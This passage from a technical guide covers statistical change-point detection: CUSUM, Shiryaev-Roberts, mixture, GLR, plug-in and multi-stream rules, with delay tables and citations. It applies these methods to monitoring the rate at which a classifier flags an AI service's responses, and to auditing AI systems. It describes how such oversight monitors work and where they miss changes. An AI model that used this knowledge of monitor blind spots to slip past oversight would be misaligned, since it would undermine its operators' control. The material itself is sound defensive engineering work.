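For flags, the designer can calculate the delay exactly. The method in Mousavi and Reynolds's *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM* starts by adjusting the assumed rate slightly so that the break-even rate is one over a whole number. Changing 10% to 9.9% puts break-even at 1 in 20. Each unflagged response then moves the CUSUM down one step, and each flagged response moves it up nineteen. A threshold of 9.21 is 110 steps from zero, so the CUSUM is a Markov chain with 110 states below the threshold.

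*A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM* (Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues) gives the expected time to an alarm from every state as (I − R)⁻¹1, where R holds the probabilities of moving between those states and 1 is a column of ones. The exact columns below apply this formula to the flag monitor. The other columns use the formulas above, with the continuous approximation for true rates of 5% and 3%.

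| True rate | Approximate delay | Best possible, first order | Exact, threshold 9.21 | Exact, threshold 5.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 31 | 38 | 24 |
| 10% | 109 | 109 | 106 | 64 |
| 6% | 558 | 344 | 357 | 179 |
| 5% | 630 | 566 | 715 | 293 |
| 3% | 11,000 | 4,200 | 15,800 | 1,775 |
| 2% (no change) | – | – | 360,000 | 10,200 |

The approximations leave out overshoot, the amount by which the statistic exceeds the threshold when it crosses. Overshoot acts like a higher threshold. It adds a few responses to the delay at a true rate of 20%, but thousands at 3%, where the delay grows exponentially with the threshold. For normally distributed data, *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses an approximation by David Siegmund that corrects for overshoot by adding 1.166 to the threshold. Flags make the statistic jump by much larger amounts, so the exact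 calculation is safer for them.

The reset at zero has the opposite effect and shortens the delay. Dividing 9.21 by the drift assumes that the statistic can fall below zero and must then climb back, but the CUSUM restarts from zero instead. At 20% this hardly matters because the statistic climbs quickly. At 6% it climbs so slowly that chance dips often reach zero, and the reset reduces the delay from 558 to 357.

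Calibrating the threshold makes an even bigger difference. Lowering it from 9.21 to 5.73 still gives an ARL of about 10,000, and cuts the delay by about 40% at a rate of 10% and by almost 90% at a rate of 3%. Some calibrated delays are shorter than the "best possible" ones because that column gives a limit for very long ARLs, and 10,000 isn't long enough for small changes. Changing the assumed rate also requires recalibrating the threshold. A CUSUM tuned to 3% needs a threshold of only about 3.13 for an ARL of 10,000, and at 5.73 its ARL would be about 160,000.

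All these delays assume the worst case, that the CUSUM is at zero when the rate changes. Most operators also restart the monitor at zero after fixing a problem, even though the fix may not have worked. Saccucci and colleagues recommend restarting halfway to the threshold instead. In their example, with a baseline of 1% and a CUSUM tuned to 2.5%, this cuts the delay at 2.5% from 527 observations to 335 and lowers the ARL by only 5%. The chemical company DuPont used such head starts in more than 100,000 CUSUMs daily.

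### Tuning to the smallest change that matters

The usual quality-control rule is to tune the monitor to the smallest change the operator would act on. If the operator would only note a rise to 2.5% in a report but would investigate a rise to 3%, the assumed rate should be 3%. Shin and colleagues chose the +1 point in their basketball example the same way.

The rule works because the drift increases with the true rate. A CUSUM tuned to 3% has its longest delay for rises to 3% or more at 3% itself, where it is optimal. No other monitor with the same ARL has a shorter worst-case delay over that whole range. (Statisticians would call 3% the least favourable alternative.)

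A monitor tuned to one size of change detects larger changes more slowly than a monitor tuned to those changes would. The table gives exact delays for two CUSUMs on the busier service, which handles 50,000 responses a day. Both have an ARL of 1.5 million responses, or one false alarm a month.

| True rate | Tuned to 10% | Tuned to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44 | 105 |
| 10% | 123 | 243 |
| 6% | 435 | 514 |
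| 5% | 940 | 713 |
| 3% | 37,000 | 3,200 |

If the rate jumps to 10%, the monitor tuned to 3% raises the alarm 120 responses, or about three and a half minutes, later than the one tuned to 10%. If the rate rises to only 3%, the monitor tuned to 10% takes nearly 18 hours, compared with about an hour and a half for the one tuned to 3%. The comparison is similar when measured by how many flagged responses beyond the normal number occur before the alarm. Tuning to 3% adds about ten when the rate jumps to 10%, while tuning to 10% adds about 340 when it rises to 3%.

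Du, Polunchenko and Sokolov (2015), in *On Robustness of the Shiryaev–Roberts Change-Point Detection Procedure under Parameter Misspecification*, found the same asymmetry for SR. They calculated delays for normally distributed data with assumed and actual shifts between 0.1 and 1 standard deviation. At an ARL of 10,000, an SR monitor tuned to a shift of 1 took 2,635 observations to detect a shift of 0.1, compared with 516 for a correctly tuned one. Tuning to 0.1 when the actual shift was 1 added far less delay, with detection taking 37 observations instead of 14.

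However, which tuning error lengthens the delay more depends on how often false alarms are allowed. At an ARL of 100, tuning to 1 when the shift was 0.1 lengthened the delay by 45%, and tuning to 0.1 when the shift was 1 lengthened it by 81%. At an ARL of 10,000, the increases were 410% and 164%. A team that tolerates very frequent false alarms therefore has less reason to tune low, but few deployed monitors can run that way.

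The designer doesn't need to identify the smallest important change precisely. Mousavi and Reynolds compared CUSUMs tuned to 2.5% and 4%, with a baseline of 1%, an ARL of about 17,000 and slightly autocorrelated data. At a true rate of 10%, the delay was 58 observations for the CUSUM tuned to 2.5% and 51 for the one tuned to 4%. At 1.5%, which is below break-even for both, the delays were 2,351 and 3,155.

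A designer can still tune too low. Picking 2.1% "to be safe" delays the detection of every large change in order to find a small one that nobody would act on, and the monitor may respond to small errors in the estimated baseline.

One assumed rate is enough when the extra delay in detecting large changes is acceptable, as it probably is for a service whose staff take half an hour to respond to an alarm. It is less suitable when the monitor triggers an automatic shutdown. If the classifier suddenly flagged every response, the CUSUM tuned to 10% would raise an alarm after 7 responses and the one tuned to 3% after 19, and those 12 extra responses could matter for a system that executes transactions. An operator who needs to detect both small and large changes quickly can use a mixture of several assumed rates.

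### When the evidence stalls

A monitor tuned to too large a change can appear to be working normally while it misses a smaller one. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) plots an example in which the change comes at observation 250 but the detection score keeps drifting downwards afterwards, and notes that this makes the detection delay very long. A CUSUM statistic with negative drift repeatedly rises after a flag or two and then falls back to zero.

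A working CUSUM resets constantly, so resets alone aren't a warning sign. At the normal rate of 2%, the CUSUM tuned to 10% is at zero about 61% of the time. This falls to 41% at a rate of 3% and 21% at 4%, but a dashboard would still show small spikes that die away.

The problem is visible in the flag rate. Over 10,000 responses at a true rate of 3%, the classifier flags about 300. The baseline rate would give about 200, with a standard deviation of 14, so the excess is far too large to be chance. Yet a CUSUM with a threshold of 9.21 has a slightly better than even chance of not having raised an alarm by then. Its operator should therefore plot the recent flag rate next to the CUSUM, with lines at the baseline and break-even rates. If the flag rate settles between the two lines while the CUSUM keeps resetting, the assumed rate is too high for the change that has occurred.

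If the flag rate stays above break-even but the CUSUM fails to climb, the likely cause is a bug, such as a scoring function that still uses an old baseline, or a CUSUM and a dashboard that read different streams. Clustered flags can't explain it, because the average log score depends only on the average flag rate.

An operator who finds a stall has good reason to investigate without waiting for the alarm. The monitor also needs a lower assumed rate and a threshold calibrated to match. The new rate should apply only to later responses, because rerunning the CUSUM over the old data with a rate chosen to fit that data would void the false-alarm guarantee.

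## Covering changes of unknown size

An operator who doesn't know how large a change will be can cover a range of sizes in three main ways. The monitor can average its evidence over several assumed rates, fit the best rate to the observed data, or estimate the rate from earlier responses and use that estimate to score the next one. All three usually take longer to detect a change than a monitor set to the true new rate, but none depends on a single guess.

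The examples below use a baseline of 2%, an ARL of 10,000 and possible new rates from 3% to 20%.

### Averaging over several rates

A mixture likelihood ratio is a weighted average of likelihood ratios over several alternatives. Suppose the designer picks rates of 3%, 5%, 10% and 20% and gives each a weight of one quarter. The monitor keeps one SR statistic per rate, updates all four after each response with the usual recursion, and raises an alarm when their weighted average reaches 10,000. With K rates, the monitor stores K numbers and makes K updates per response, however long it runs.

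After the eighth of the ten responses used earlier to illustrate CUSUM and SR, the four statistics are 20, 68, 361 and 1,663. Their average is 528, well above that example's threshold of 100.

Averaging preserves the false-alarm guarantee. While the rate is 2%, each statistic's expected value at the time of the alarm is at most the expected time of the alarm. The same bound holds for their average, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. Shin and colleagues state this for any weighted average with fixed weights that add up to one.

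In betting terms, the sceptic splits each one-unit stake into four bets of a quarter. Any one bet can trigger the alarm alone if it grows 40,000-fold. Detecting a change to one of the four rates therefore takes at most log 4, or 1.39, more units of evidence than the 9.21 needed by a monitor set to that rate. At a rate of 10%, collecting the extra evidence takes about 16 more responses.

The designer must average the running statistics, not the likelihood ratios of single responses. Averaging the four ratios at each response and multiplying the results gives exactly the likelihood ratio for the average rate, 9.5%. The resulting monitor still has a valid ARL, but its break-even rate is about 4.9%, so it would miss the small changes that the designer included the 3% rate to catch.

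### Fitting the rate after seeing the data

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) uses whichever alternative fits the data best. After each response, for every possible change point, the monitor computes the share of responses flagged since then. It raises that share to 3% if it is lower, or reduces it to 20% if it is higher, and calculates the log-likelihood ratio for the resulting rate. The GLR statistic is the largest of these log-likelihood ratios.

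The designer doesn't have to choose a grid of rates, but the number of possible change points grows with every response, and so does the computation. The usual remedy is to consider only change points within the last w responses. Wang and Xie report that this takes memory on the order of w and, in general, computation on the order of w² or more per observation. Flags need less computation because running totals give the count since each change point in one step, so each response takes about w steps.

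The window has to be long enough to detect the smallest change. If 3% of responses are flagged, a window of 1,000 holds about 2.2 units of evidence, so the statistic can reach 9.21 only through an unusual cluster of flags. A jump to 20% supplies 9.21 units in about 31 responses. Shin and colleagues note that the best window is known only as the ARL tends to infinity. At any particular ARL, it depends on the size of the change, which the operator doesn't know. Wang and Xie also point to recent algorithms that compute the GLR efficiently for shifts in a normal mean or a Poisson rate. Hourly counts of rare flags are approximately Poisson, so the Poisson version may suit a flag monitor.

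The guarantee at a threshold of 10,000 does not apply to the GLR, as a single response shows. If the classifier flags the response, the best-fitting rate is 20%, with a likelihood ratio of 10. If not, the best-fitting rate is 3%, with a ratio of 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. At the baseline rate of 2%, the average ratio is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.99 = 1.17, but an e-value can average at most one when nothing has changed. The average is too high because the GLR uses the rate that best fits the outcome, rather than a rate fixed beforehand.

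The excess grows as data accumulate. By a standard large-sample approximation, the best-fitting likelihood ratio for a bet that opens at the first response has an expected value of about 24 after 10,000 responses. Shin and colleagues therefore warn that replacing the average over alternatives with a supremum, the largest value over the whole range, does not generally give a valid e-detector.

A GLR monitor therefore needs a higher threshold, set by simulation or a separate proof. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) gives explicit thresholds that cap the chance of a false alarm for data whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. With a 1% cap, the paper's GLR threshold at the 10,000th observation is about 74 on the log scale, compared with about 24 for a CUSUM that is given the distributions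 before and after the change, with the paper's tuning constant set to 2. This comparison overstates how much the threshold must rise when the size of the change is unknown, because the paper's GLR also has to estimate the baseline mean and the proof sets the threshold higher than necessary. Even so, an operator who used a threshold of 74 would wait a long time for an alarm.

### Estimating the rate as the data arrive

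Before response n arrives, a plug-in monitor estimates the new rate from responses 1 to n − 1. It then scores response n with the likelihood ratio for that estimate, updates its CUSUM or SR statistic, and revises the estimate. Because the estimate is fixed before the response arrives, the likelihood ratio still averages one under the baseline, whatever the estimate is. The threshold of 10,000 therefore remains valid, and the computation per response can be constant.

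The main difficulty is choosing which past responses to use when estimating the new rate. Suppose the flag rate has been 2% for 50,000 responses and then jumps to 10%. An average over the whole history takes another 7,100 responses to rise above 3%. A monitor that uses this average but restricts its estimates to between 3% and 20% would behave like one tuned to 3% until then.

A short window adapts faster but gives noisy estimates. Estimating the rate from w responses reduces the evidence by roughly 1/(2w) units per response. With w = 200, this loss is 0.0025, more than the 0.0022 gained from a rise to 3%. (Restricting the estimate to at least 3% roughly halves the loss.) A window of 2,000 reduces the loss to 0.00025 but takes much longer to fill with data from after the change. Shin and colleagues often found longer windows better in their simulations, and suggest using the longest computationally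 manageable window when nothing else guides the choice.

For a given change point, the plug-in method can use a weighted average of the four rates as its estimate for the next response. The weights start equal, and after each response the monitor multiplies each weight by the probability of that outcome under its rate, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The product of the plug-in likelihood ratios then exactly equals the mixture likelihood ratio. A mixture of SR statistics does this for every change point at once, without having to decide which responses are too old, so it is more convenient for a single flag rate. Plug-in estimates are more useful when a change could affect many quantities and a grid would need too many points.

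Plug-in methods also work without a model of the raw data. In *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*, van Meer and Koning (2025) test whether a policy has had any effect by ranking each new outcome among earlier ones. When they don't know what an effect would look like, they estimate it from the previous ranks. In their simulations, testing continuously lost little power compared with waiting for a fixed sample size, especially when they specified the expected effect size accurately.

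### A grid with a guaranteed delay

Shin and colleagues give a method for choosing the rates and weights of a mixture, with a bound on the worst-case delay. The designer supplies the smallest and largest changes that matter. The algorithm computes the KL divergence of each from the baseline, then places alternatives between them on a geometric grid, so that each alternative has η times the KL divergence of the next smaller one.

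For independent flags after the change, they prove that the worst-case delay is at most

g/KL + V/KL² + 1.

KL is the divergence of the true new rate from the baseline, V is the variance of the log score at that rate, and g is the evidence the monitor may need, which replaces log(ARL) in the basic law. For large ARLs, g is at most

η × [log(ARL) + log(1 + K)],

where K is the number of grid steps. The algorithm chooses the spacing that makes this as small as possible. The term log(1 + K) is the cost of dividing the stake among more alternatives, and η covers the mismatch when the true rate falls between two grid points.

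The calculation for the flag monitor starts from a KL divergence of 0.002215 for a rise to 3% and 0.2982 for a rise to 20%. Their ratio is 134.6. With η = 1.076, it takes 67 steps to multiply the KL divergence by 134.6, which gives

g = 1.076 × (9.21 + log 68) = 1.076 × (9.21 + 4.22) = 14.45.

The required evidence therefore rises by 57%, from 9.21 to 14.45. A coarse grid (η = 2) needs only 8 steps but gives g = 22.8, and a very fine grid (η = 1.01) needs 493 steps and gives g = 15.6.

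The resulting rates begin at 3% and 3.04% and end at about 19.1% and 20%. All get the same weight except 20%, which gets about a third as much. The monitor updates about 67 numbers per response, which takes negligible computation.

The bound is conservative. For a jump to 10%, the guaranteed delay is 209 responses, including 171 from g/KL and 36 from the variance term. The basic law gives 109 when the new rate is known in advance. The next table compares first-order delays, which omit the variance term, all at a threshold of 10,000.

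| True rate | Rate known | Four rates, equal weights | Grid of Shin and colleagues, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4,200 | 4,800 | 6,500 |
| 4% | 1,160 | 1,560 | 1,820 |
| 6% | 344 | 411 | 540 |
| 10% | 109 | 126 | 171 |
| 20% | 31 | 36 | 48 |

The hand-picked mixture of four rates has shorter delays in every row. Its worst case between 3% and 20% is a rate of about 3.9%, where it needs the equivalent of 12.9 units of evidence. The fine grid doesn't necessarily perform worse in practice, because the statistics for many neighbouring alternatives grow together after a change and the proof doesn't account for this. But a designer has little reason to run 67 statistics for a single flag rate when four or five cover the range.

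The table also overstates the value of mixtures at an ARL of 10,000. With the same threshold of 9.21 on the log scale, a CUSUM tuned only to 3% would take about 294 responses to detect a jump to 10%, more than twice as long as the four-rate mixture. Calibration lowers the CUSUM's threshold to about 3.13 and its delay to roughly 100 responses. It would also shorten the mixture's delay, but by a smaller factor. The mixture is more useful at long ARLs or when the operator can't simulate a threshold.

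The proof of the bound also gives a safe threshold for the GLR. Shin and colleagues show that whenever the GLR for a given change point reaches g, the mixture for that change point has already reached 1/α. A GLR monitor with a threshold of 14.45 therefore never raises an alarm before the mixture does, so its ARL is also at least 10,000.

The same method works for scores between 0 and 1. If the baseline mean is at most m, the bet on a score X multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(X/m − 1), where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that replaces the assumed rate. The mixture averages over values of λ. The basketball monitor described earlier used 190 alternatives of nearly this form. With the same threshold, its SR version raised the alarm on 10 March 2015 and its CUSUM version on 6 February 2016.

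### When there is no smallest change

Some operators cannot specify the smallest change that matters. A fixed grid cannot extend all the way to 2%, because it would need infinitely many steps. Shin and colleagues instead start with a grid over the range where the designer expects a change and add smaller alternatives over time. The number of alternatives grows with the logarithm of the number of responses, so the monitor slows down only gradually.

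Each new alternative has a smaller weight than the ones before it. The algorithm rescales the weights for later bets so that they still sum to one for each new bet. This preserves the ARL guarantee as the mixture changes. The designer also assigns a share r, between 0 and 1, of the false-alarm budget to the expected range of change sizes and the rest to smaller changes.

The delay bound has two extra terms for a change below the expected range, because the required evidence rises slowly with the number of grid steps below the range and the monitor may have to wait until it adds a small enough alternative. In practice this wait is short compared with the time needed to detect the change. If the expected range starts at 3% and the rate rises to 2.1% when monitoring begins, the monitor adds a matching alternative within a few hundred responses, but detecting the rise takes about 370,000 responses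 even when that rate is known in advance.

An open-ended range therefore adds little overhead, but it again makes the monitor sensitive to errors in the baseline estimate. A monitor that can eventually detect a rise from 2% to 2.1% will also eventually raise a false alarm if the baseline was underestimated by 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the standard error from 10,000 reference responses. Setting a smallest change to detect makes more sense unless the operator has a very large reference sample or a generous upper bound on the baseline rate.

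### How the methods compare in simulation

Shin and colleagues tested their mixtures on independent yes-or-no data whose rate rose from 0.5 to 0.6. They gave one CUSUM the new rate and the other methods only a range for it, 0.51 to 0.99. The target ARL was 500, and the change came after 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 observations, with 5,000 runs for each setting. They used simulations to set the thresholds for the informed CUSUM, the GLR and the CUSUM mixture, but used the universal threshold of 500 for the SR mixture.

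The GLR had the longest worst average delay, 123.7 observations, even though it took the most computation. The informed CUSUM's was 91.3, and both mixtures fell between the two. The SR mixture did well overall despite its conservative threshold, and for changes close to observation 500 its average delay was shorter than that of the informed CUSUM. CUSUM's optimality concerns the worst change point, so this result doesn't contradict it. Shin and colleagues suggest that SR does better on late changes because it sums over the possible change points. In most settings, the SR mixture also had the fewest runs with a false alarm before the change.

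This is good evidence that a mixture can perform well without a simulated threshold, but it covers only one size of change, at an ARL far shorter than most operators would accept. The basic law would give a delay of about 309 observations for the informed CUSUM, more than three times the simulated figure, so an ARL of 500 is far from the conditions the theory describes. The ranking of the methods could differ at an ARL of a million.

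### Choosing the weights

Detecting a change to a rate with weight ω takes at most log(1/ω) extra units of evidence. Suppose several past incidents pushed the flag rate to about 10%, so the operator gives that rate a weight of 70% and the other three 10% each. Compared with equal weights, this shortens the first-order delay for a jump to 10% from 126 responses to 114, but lengthens the delay for a rise to 3% from about 4,800 responses to 5,200.

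Informed weights therefore help only a little when they are right and do little harm when they are wrong. Even a weight of 1% adds only 4.6 units to the evidence needed for an alarm, while a wrong guess in a single-rate monitor can do far more damage. Rough judgement is a reasonable way to set the weights, as long as every part of the range keeps some weight.

What counts as spreading the weights "evenly" also depends on how the grid is spaced. About 41% of the alternatives lie between 3% and 5% on the geometric grid, compared with only about 12% on a grid with equal steps in the flag rate. The geometric grid therefore gives more weight to small changes, which is useful because evidence for them builds up slowly. One extra unit of evidence takes about 450 responses to collect at a flag rate of 3% and only 12 at 10%. Small changes still need more when the extra evidence is measured in flags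 above the normal number, at about 4.5 for a rate of 3% and one for 10%.

Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen proposed a formal rule for choosing bets against a composite alternative. Their GROW criterion (growth-rate optimal in the worst case) picks the bet with the largest average log growth under the least favourable alternative. For rates from 3% to 20%, that is the bet tuned to 3%, which matches the rule of tuning to the smallest change that matters. If the rate jumps to 10%, this bet's average log growth is 0.031 per response, compared with 0.084 for a bet tuned to 10%.

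GROW becomes less useful as the range approaches the baseline. If the range starts at 2.1%, the GROW bet is tuned to 2.1% and gains only 0.004 units per response after a jump to 10%. If the range includes every rate above 2%, no bet has a positive guaranteed growth rate, because the alternatives' KL divergence from the baseline shrinks to zero as their rates approach 2%. Never betting also has a growth rate of zero, so by this criterion a monitor that never raises an alarm is as good as any other.

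Relative GROW, or REGROW, compares each bet with the best bet for the true rate and minimizes the largest shortfall. A rate just above 2% no longer dominates the choice, because even the best bet gains almost nothing at that rate, so a cautious bet falls only slightly short of it.

REGROW gives sensible results for monitoring only if the designer applies it to long runs. For a single response and a range of 3% to 20%, it selects a bet tuned to about 10.4%, which makes the shortfall equal at both ends of the range. Repeated on every response, this bet loses 0.038 units per response at a rate of 3%, and its shortfall grows without limit. A mixture's total shortfall at any of its K rates is at most log K, however long the run, so REGROW favours a mixture over long runs.

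Ram and Ramdas extend this idea beyond flag rates. When the baseline is weakly compact, they construct an e-process that meets the relative criterion asymptotically. For every alternative, its growth per observation approaches the KL divergence from the nearest member of the baseline, and the designer doesn't have to specify a smallest change or list the alternatives. Their result applies to sequential tests of data that follow one distribution throughout. It guarantees the long-run growth rate but doesn't bound how long the e-process takes to reach it, so it is weaker guidance for a monitor that should react within a hundred responses.

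### Fixed and learned alternatives in AI audits

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and plug-in alternatives on AI evaluation data. The auditor looks for a failure mode, defined as a subgroup that makes up at least 5% of inputs and on which the system's average score is below a target. It uses earlier results to choose each new test case and may need many attempts to find such a subgroup. Once it finds one, the scores of the chosen cases drop, much as they would after a change point.

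The study used four statistics, each with at most a 5% chance of ever falsely reporting a failure mode. The simplest was a likelihood ratio that started at the first case and used a fixed failure rate. The second replaced the fixed rate with a plug-in estimate. The other two added up likelihood ratios over all possible starting points, as SR does, one with the fixed rate and one with the estimate. The weights on the starting points summed to one, which is necessary to cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

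In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and simulated a system whose accuracy on chemistry questions dropped by a large, medium or small amount, or not at all. They repeated each setting 100 times. The plug-in statistic with many starting points detected failure modes most often, and the plug-in versions generally did better than the fixed ones. Adding starting points helped the plug-in statistic but made little difference to the fixed one.

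They attribute the difference to the auditor's learning period. A plug-in statistic with many starting points can ignore the early cases and adapt its estimate to the subgroup the auditor eventually finds. With a single starting point, its estimates must work well from the first case. With a fixed rate, a new starting point discards early losses but cannot improve the bet.

The second experiment used an existing language-model system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human annotators had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The target was 83% agreement. The system agreed with the annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The plug-in statistic with many starting points again had the highest power and needed the fewest cases, except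 when compared with an auditor who already knew which categories were weak.

These results support learning the size of a change when nobody can specify it in advance. They apply only partly to a runtime monitor, because it usually can't choose its next observation. The auditor's search also affects how soon a failure becomes visible. In the first experiment, an auditor who knew the failure mode from the start could confirm it in as few as 15 to 25 cases using only the fixed likelihood ratio. The study didn't include a mixture over fixed rates, so it doesn't show whether a plug-in estimate is better than such a mixture.

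## Detecting changes confined to part of the traffic or to a short period

A runtime monitor can sort responses by prompt category, user group, language or the tool the model calls, and treat each group as its own stream. It can also watch for changes that last only a few dozen responses. Unlike an auditor, it can't choose test cases to look for a weak subgroup.

Sorting traffic by category helps when the mix shifts. Suppose medical prompts have a normal flag rate of 6% and grow from 10% to 20% of the traffic, while the flag rate for everything else stays at about 1.56%. The overall rate rises from 2% to 2.44%, although no category's flag rate has changed. This rise will eventually trigger an alarm in a pooled monitor, but not in one with a separate baseline for each category.

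Splitting traffic into categories has a drawback, because each category needs its own baseline. If the operator spreads 10,000 clean responses over 50 categories, each gets 200, and the standard error of a 2% rate grows from 0.14 percentage points to 1. Fine splits are therefore better for detecting large jumps than small rises.

### Fifty categories

Suppose there are 50 equally common categories, each with a known flag rate of 2%, and the operator wants an ARL of 10,000. The simplest monitor pools all responses into one stream. At the other extreme, a monitor keeps a separate statistic for each category. The multi-chart CUSUM bases its alarm on the largest of the 50 statistics. The SR version averages them with equal weights of 1/50, so raising an alarm from a single category takes log 50, or 3.91, more units of evidence than the usual 9.21.

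The table gives first-order delays, counted in responses across all traffic.

| Change | Pooled stream | Weight 1/50 per category |
|---|---|---|
| One category rises to 20% | 29,400 | 2,200 |
| Five categories rise to 20% | 1,400 | 2,200 |
| All categories rise to 4% | 1,160 | 82,700 |

When one category jumps to 20%, the overall rate only reaches 2.36%, so each response provides very little evidence of the change. The category's own statistic needs 44 responses from that category, which take about 2,200 responses overall to arrive because only one in 50 belongs to it. When all the categories rise to 4%, the pooled monitor uses every response, while each category's statistic uses only a fiftieth of them.

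These figures assume that each monitor is given the new rate, and the right-hand column does not account for the combined evidence from several categories. This omission matters most in the last row. By a continuous approximation, the first of the 50 categories to cross its threshold would do so after roughly 30,000 responses, which is still about 26 times the pooled delay.

The delay of 2,200 also includes an unnecessary correction for the number of categories. If the monitor opens a new bet on a category only when a response from that category arrives, it opens just one bet per response. The plain sum of the 50 SR statistics is then an e-detector, so the threshold of 10,000 stays valid without any weights and the delay falls to about 1,540. This only works if each response belongs to a single category. Most of the published theory concerns streams that all produce an observation at every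 time step, as sensors do, or as categories would if the operator summarized each one every hour. In that setting, the correction for the number of streams is necessary.

### Sums and mixtures

Neither column does well when five categories change. If the operator knew which five to watch, the first-order delay would be about 310 responses.

Yajun Mei proposed adding up the CUSUMs of several streams and raising an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. This rule needs only one simple update per stream. It also allows the change to reach different streams at different times, as in a staged rollout of a model update. Its weakness is that the CUSUMs of unaffected streams keep rising above zero by chance, which adds noise to the total.

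Yao Xie and David Siegmund proposed a mixture in which each stream is affected with probability p. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the statistic for a candidate change point as the sum over streams of

log(1 − p + p × LR).

For each candidate change point, the monitor sums log(1 − p + p·LR) over all streams, where p is the assumed fraction of streams affected and LR is the stream's likelihood ratio since that point. It then uses the candidate with the largest sum. With p = 0.1, a stream with a likelihood ratio of 2 adds 0.095 to the sum, whereas its plain log-likelihood ratio would add 0.69. A stream with a ratio of 1,000 adds 4.6 instead of 6.9. The formula therefore shrinks weak evidence, which is mostly noise, and keeps most of the strong evidence.

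The formula also avoids tracking each possible subset of affected categories separately. Fifty categories have about 10¹⁵ subsets, far too many to track one by one. If each category is affected independently with probability p, and the streams are independent, the weighted average of the likelihood ratios over all subsets equals the product of the 50 terms 1 − p + p × LR. The log of this product is the sum above.

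If the designer fixes the new rate in advance, this is a genuine mixture, and summing it over all candidate change points gives an e-detector with the usual threshold. Xie and Siegmund instead use the best-fitting size of change in each stream, as a GLR does, so their threshold has to be set by simulation. The rule also lacks a simple recursion, and implementations usually look back over a fixed window. *Asymptotically Optimal Quickest Change Detection in Multistream Data* (Tartakovsky, 2018) averages over both the affected subset and the size of the change instead of using the best fit.

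### How delay depends on the number of affected streams

Chan (2015), in *Optimal Sequential Detection in Multi-Stream Data*, works out the shortest possible delay when the number of streams N is large. In this model, every stream reports a normally distributed value at each time step, and the change raises the mean by μ standard deviations in V of the streams. The delay follows one of three laws:

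- If V is well above √(N × log ARL), the first observation after the change is enough.
- If V is between log(ARL) and √(N × log ARL), the delay grows in proportion to log N.
- If V is below log(ARL), the delay is roughly log(ARL)/(V × KL), where KL is the divergence for one affected stream. This is the basic law with the evidence from V streams added together.

For 50 streams and an ARL of 10,000, the boundaries are at about 9 and 21 affected streams. *Optimal Sequential Detection by Sparsity Likelihood* (Huang, 2023) proves that the constant in the third law is exact when V is far enough below log(ARL).

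In the middle range, the delay is about 2ρ × log(N)/μ². The constant ρ depends on β and ζ, where the affected fraction is N^(−β) and log(ARL) is N^ζ. It equals β − (1 − ζ)/2 for β up to ¾(1 − ζ), and (√(1 − ζ) − √(1 − ζ − β))² above that. With 10 affected streams out of 10,000, a shift of one standard deviation and an ARL of 5,000, the formula gives a delay of about 10 observations. Chan's best rule took 13.3 in simulation, so the theory is a fair guide at that scale. With only 50 categories, the boundaries between ranges will be less sharp.

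Chan's rule resembles Xie and Siegmund's but discounts each stream's evidence more heavily, down to the weakest level detectable in the data. It achieves the shortest possible delay in all three ranges and doesn't require the number of affected streams as an input.

### Combining p-values

Hourly flag counts fit these normal models poorly because, at 50,000 responses a day, each of the 50 categories averages less than one flag an hour. Some newer rules start from a p-value for each stream, which the operator can compute from whatever distribution the counts follow.

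Huang's sparsity-likelihood rule gives a p-value of p a score of

log(1 + a × [1/(p(2 − log p)²) − ½] + b × [1/√p − 2])

and adds the scores. The numbers a and b are small and shrink as the number of streams grows. The first bracket responds most to extremely small p-values, which suits a change in one or two streams, and the second to moderately small ones in many streams. Both brackets average zero when the p-values are uniform, so for a fixed time and a fixed candidate change point the expression inside the logarithm is an e-value.

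Higher criticism, a method from large-scale hypothesis testing, tests whether there are more small p-values than expected by chance. Suppose five of 50 categories have p-values below 0.01. Chance would produce 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so the excess is 6.4 standard deviations. The statistic is the largest such excess over a range of cut-offs. In *Higher-Criticism for Sparse Multi-Stream Change-Point Detection*, Gong, Kipnis and Xie (2024) compute a p-value for each stream (here, a category) from its CUSUM or GLR and update the higher criticism statistic at every time step. They prove that, for normally distributed data, the detection delay approaches the theoretical minimum as the number of streams grows, even if the designer doesn't know how many streams are affected or how large the shift is. When the alarm sounds, the operator can also list the suspect categories,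 which are those with p-values below the cut-off that gave the largest excess.

### Simulated delays

The next table compares these rules on 100 streams at an ARL of about 5,000, with a shift of one standard deviation in each affected stream. The first row is calculated with Siegmund's approximation for a pooled CUSUM tuned to the true shift. The other rows are simulation results from Chan's and Huang's papers. Chan took some of these results, including the largest-stream and Xie–Siegmund rows, from an earlier study by Xie and Siegmund.

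| Affected streams | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled CUSUM | 480 | 44 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| Largest single stream | 25.5 | 15.5 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| Sum of CUSUMs | 53.2 | 15.7 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Xie and Siegmund, p = 0.1 | 31.6 | 10.4 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Chan | 26.8 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Huang | 25.9 | 9.7 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

Chan's and Huang's rules are close to the best in every column. They do almost as well as the largest-stream rule when one stream changes and almost as well as pooling when all of them do. The differences between Chan's and Huang's rules are within simulation error or close to it. An operator who doesn't know how widespread a change will be has little reason to choose pooling or the largest-stream rule instead, except that both are much simpler to run.

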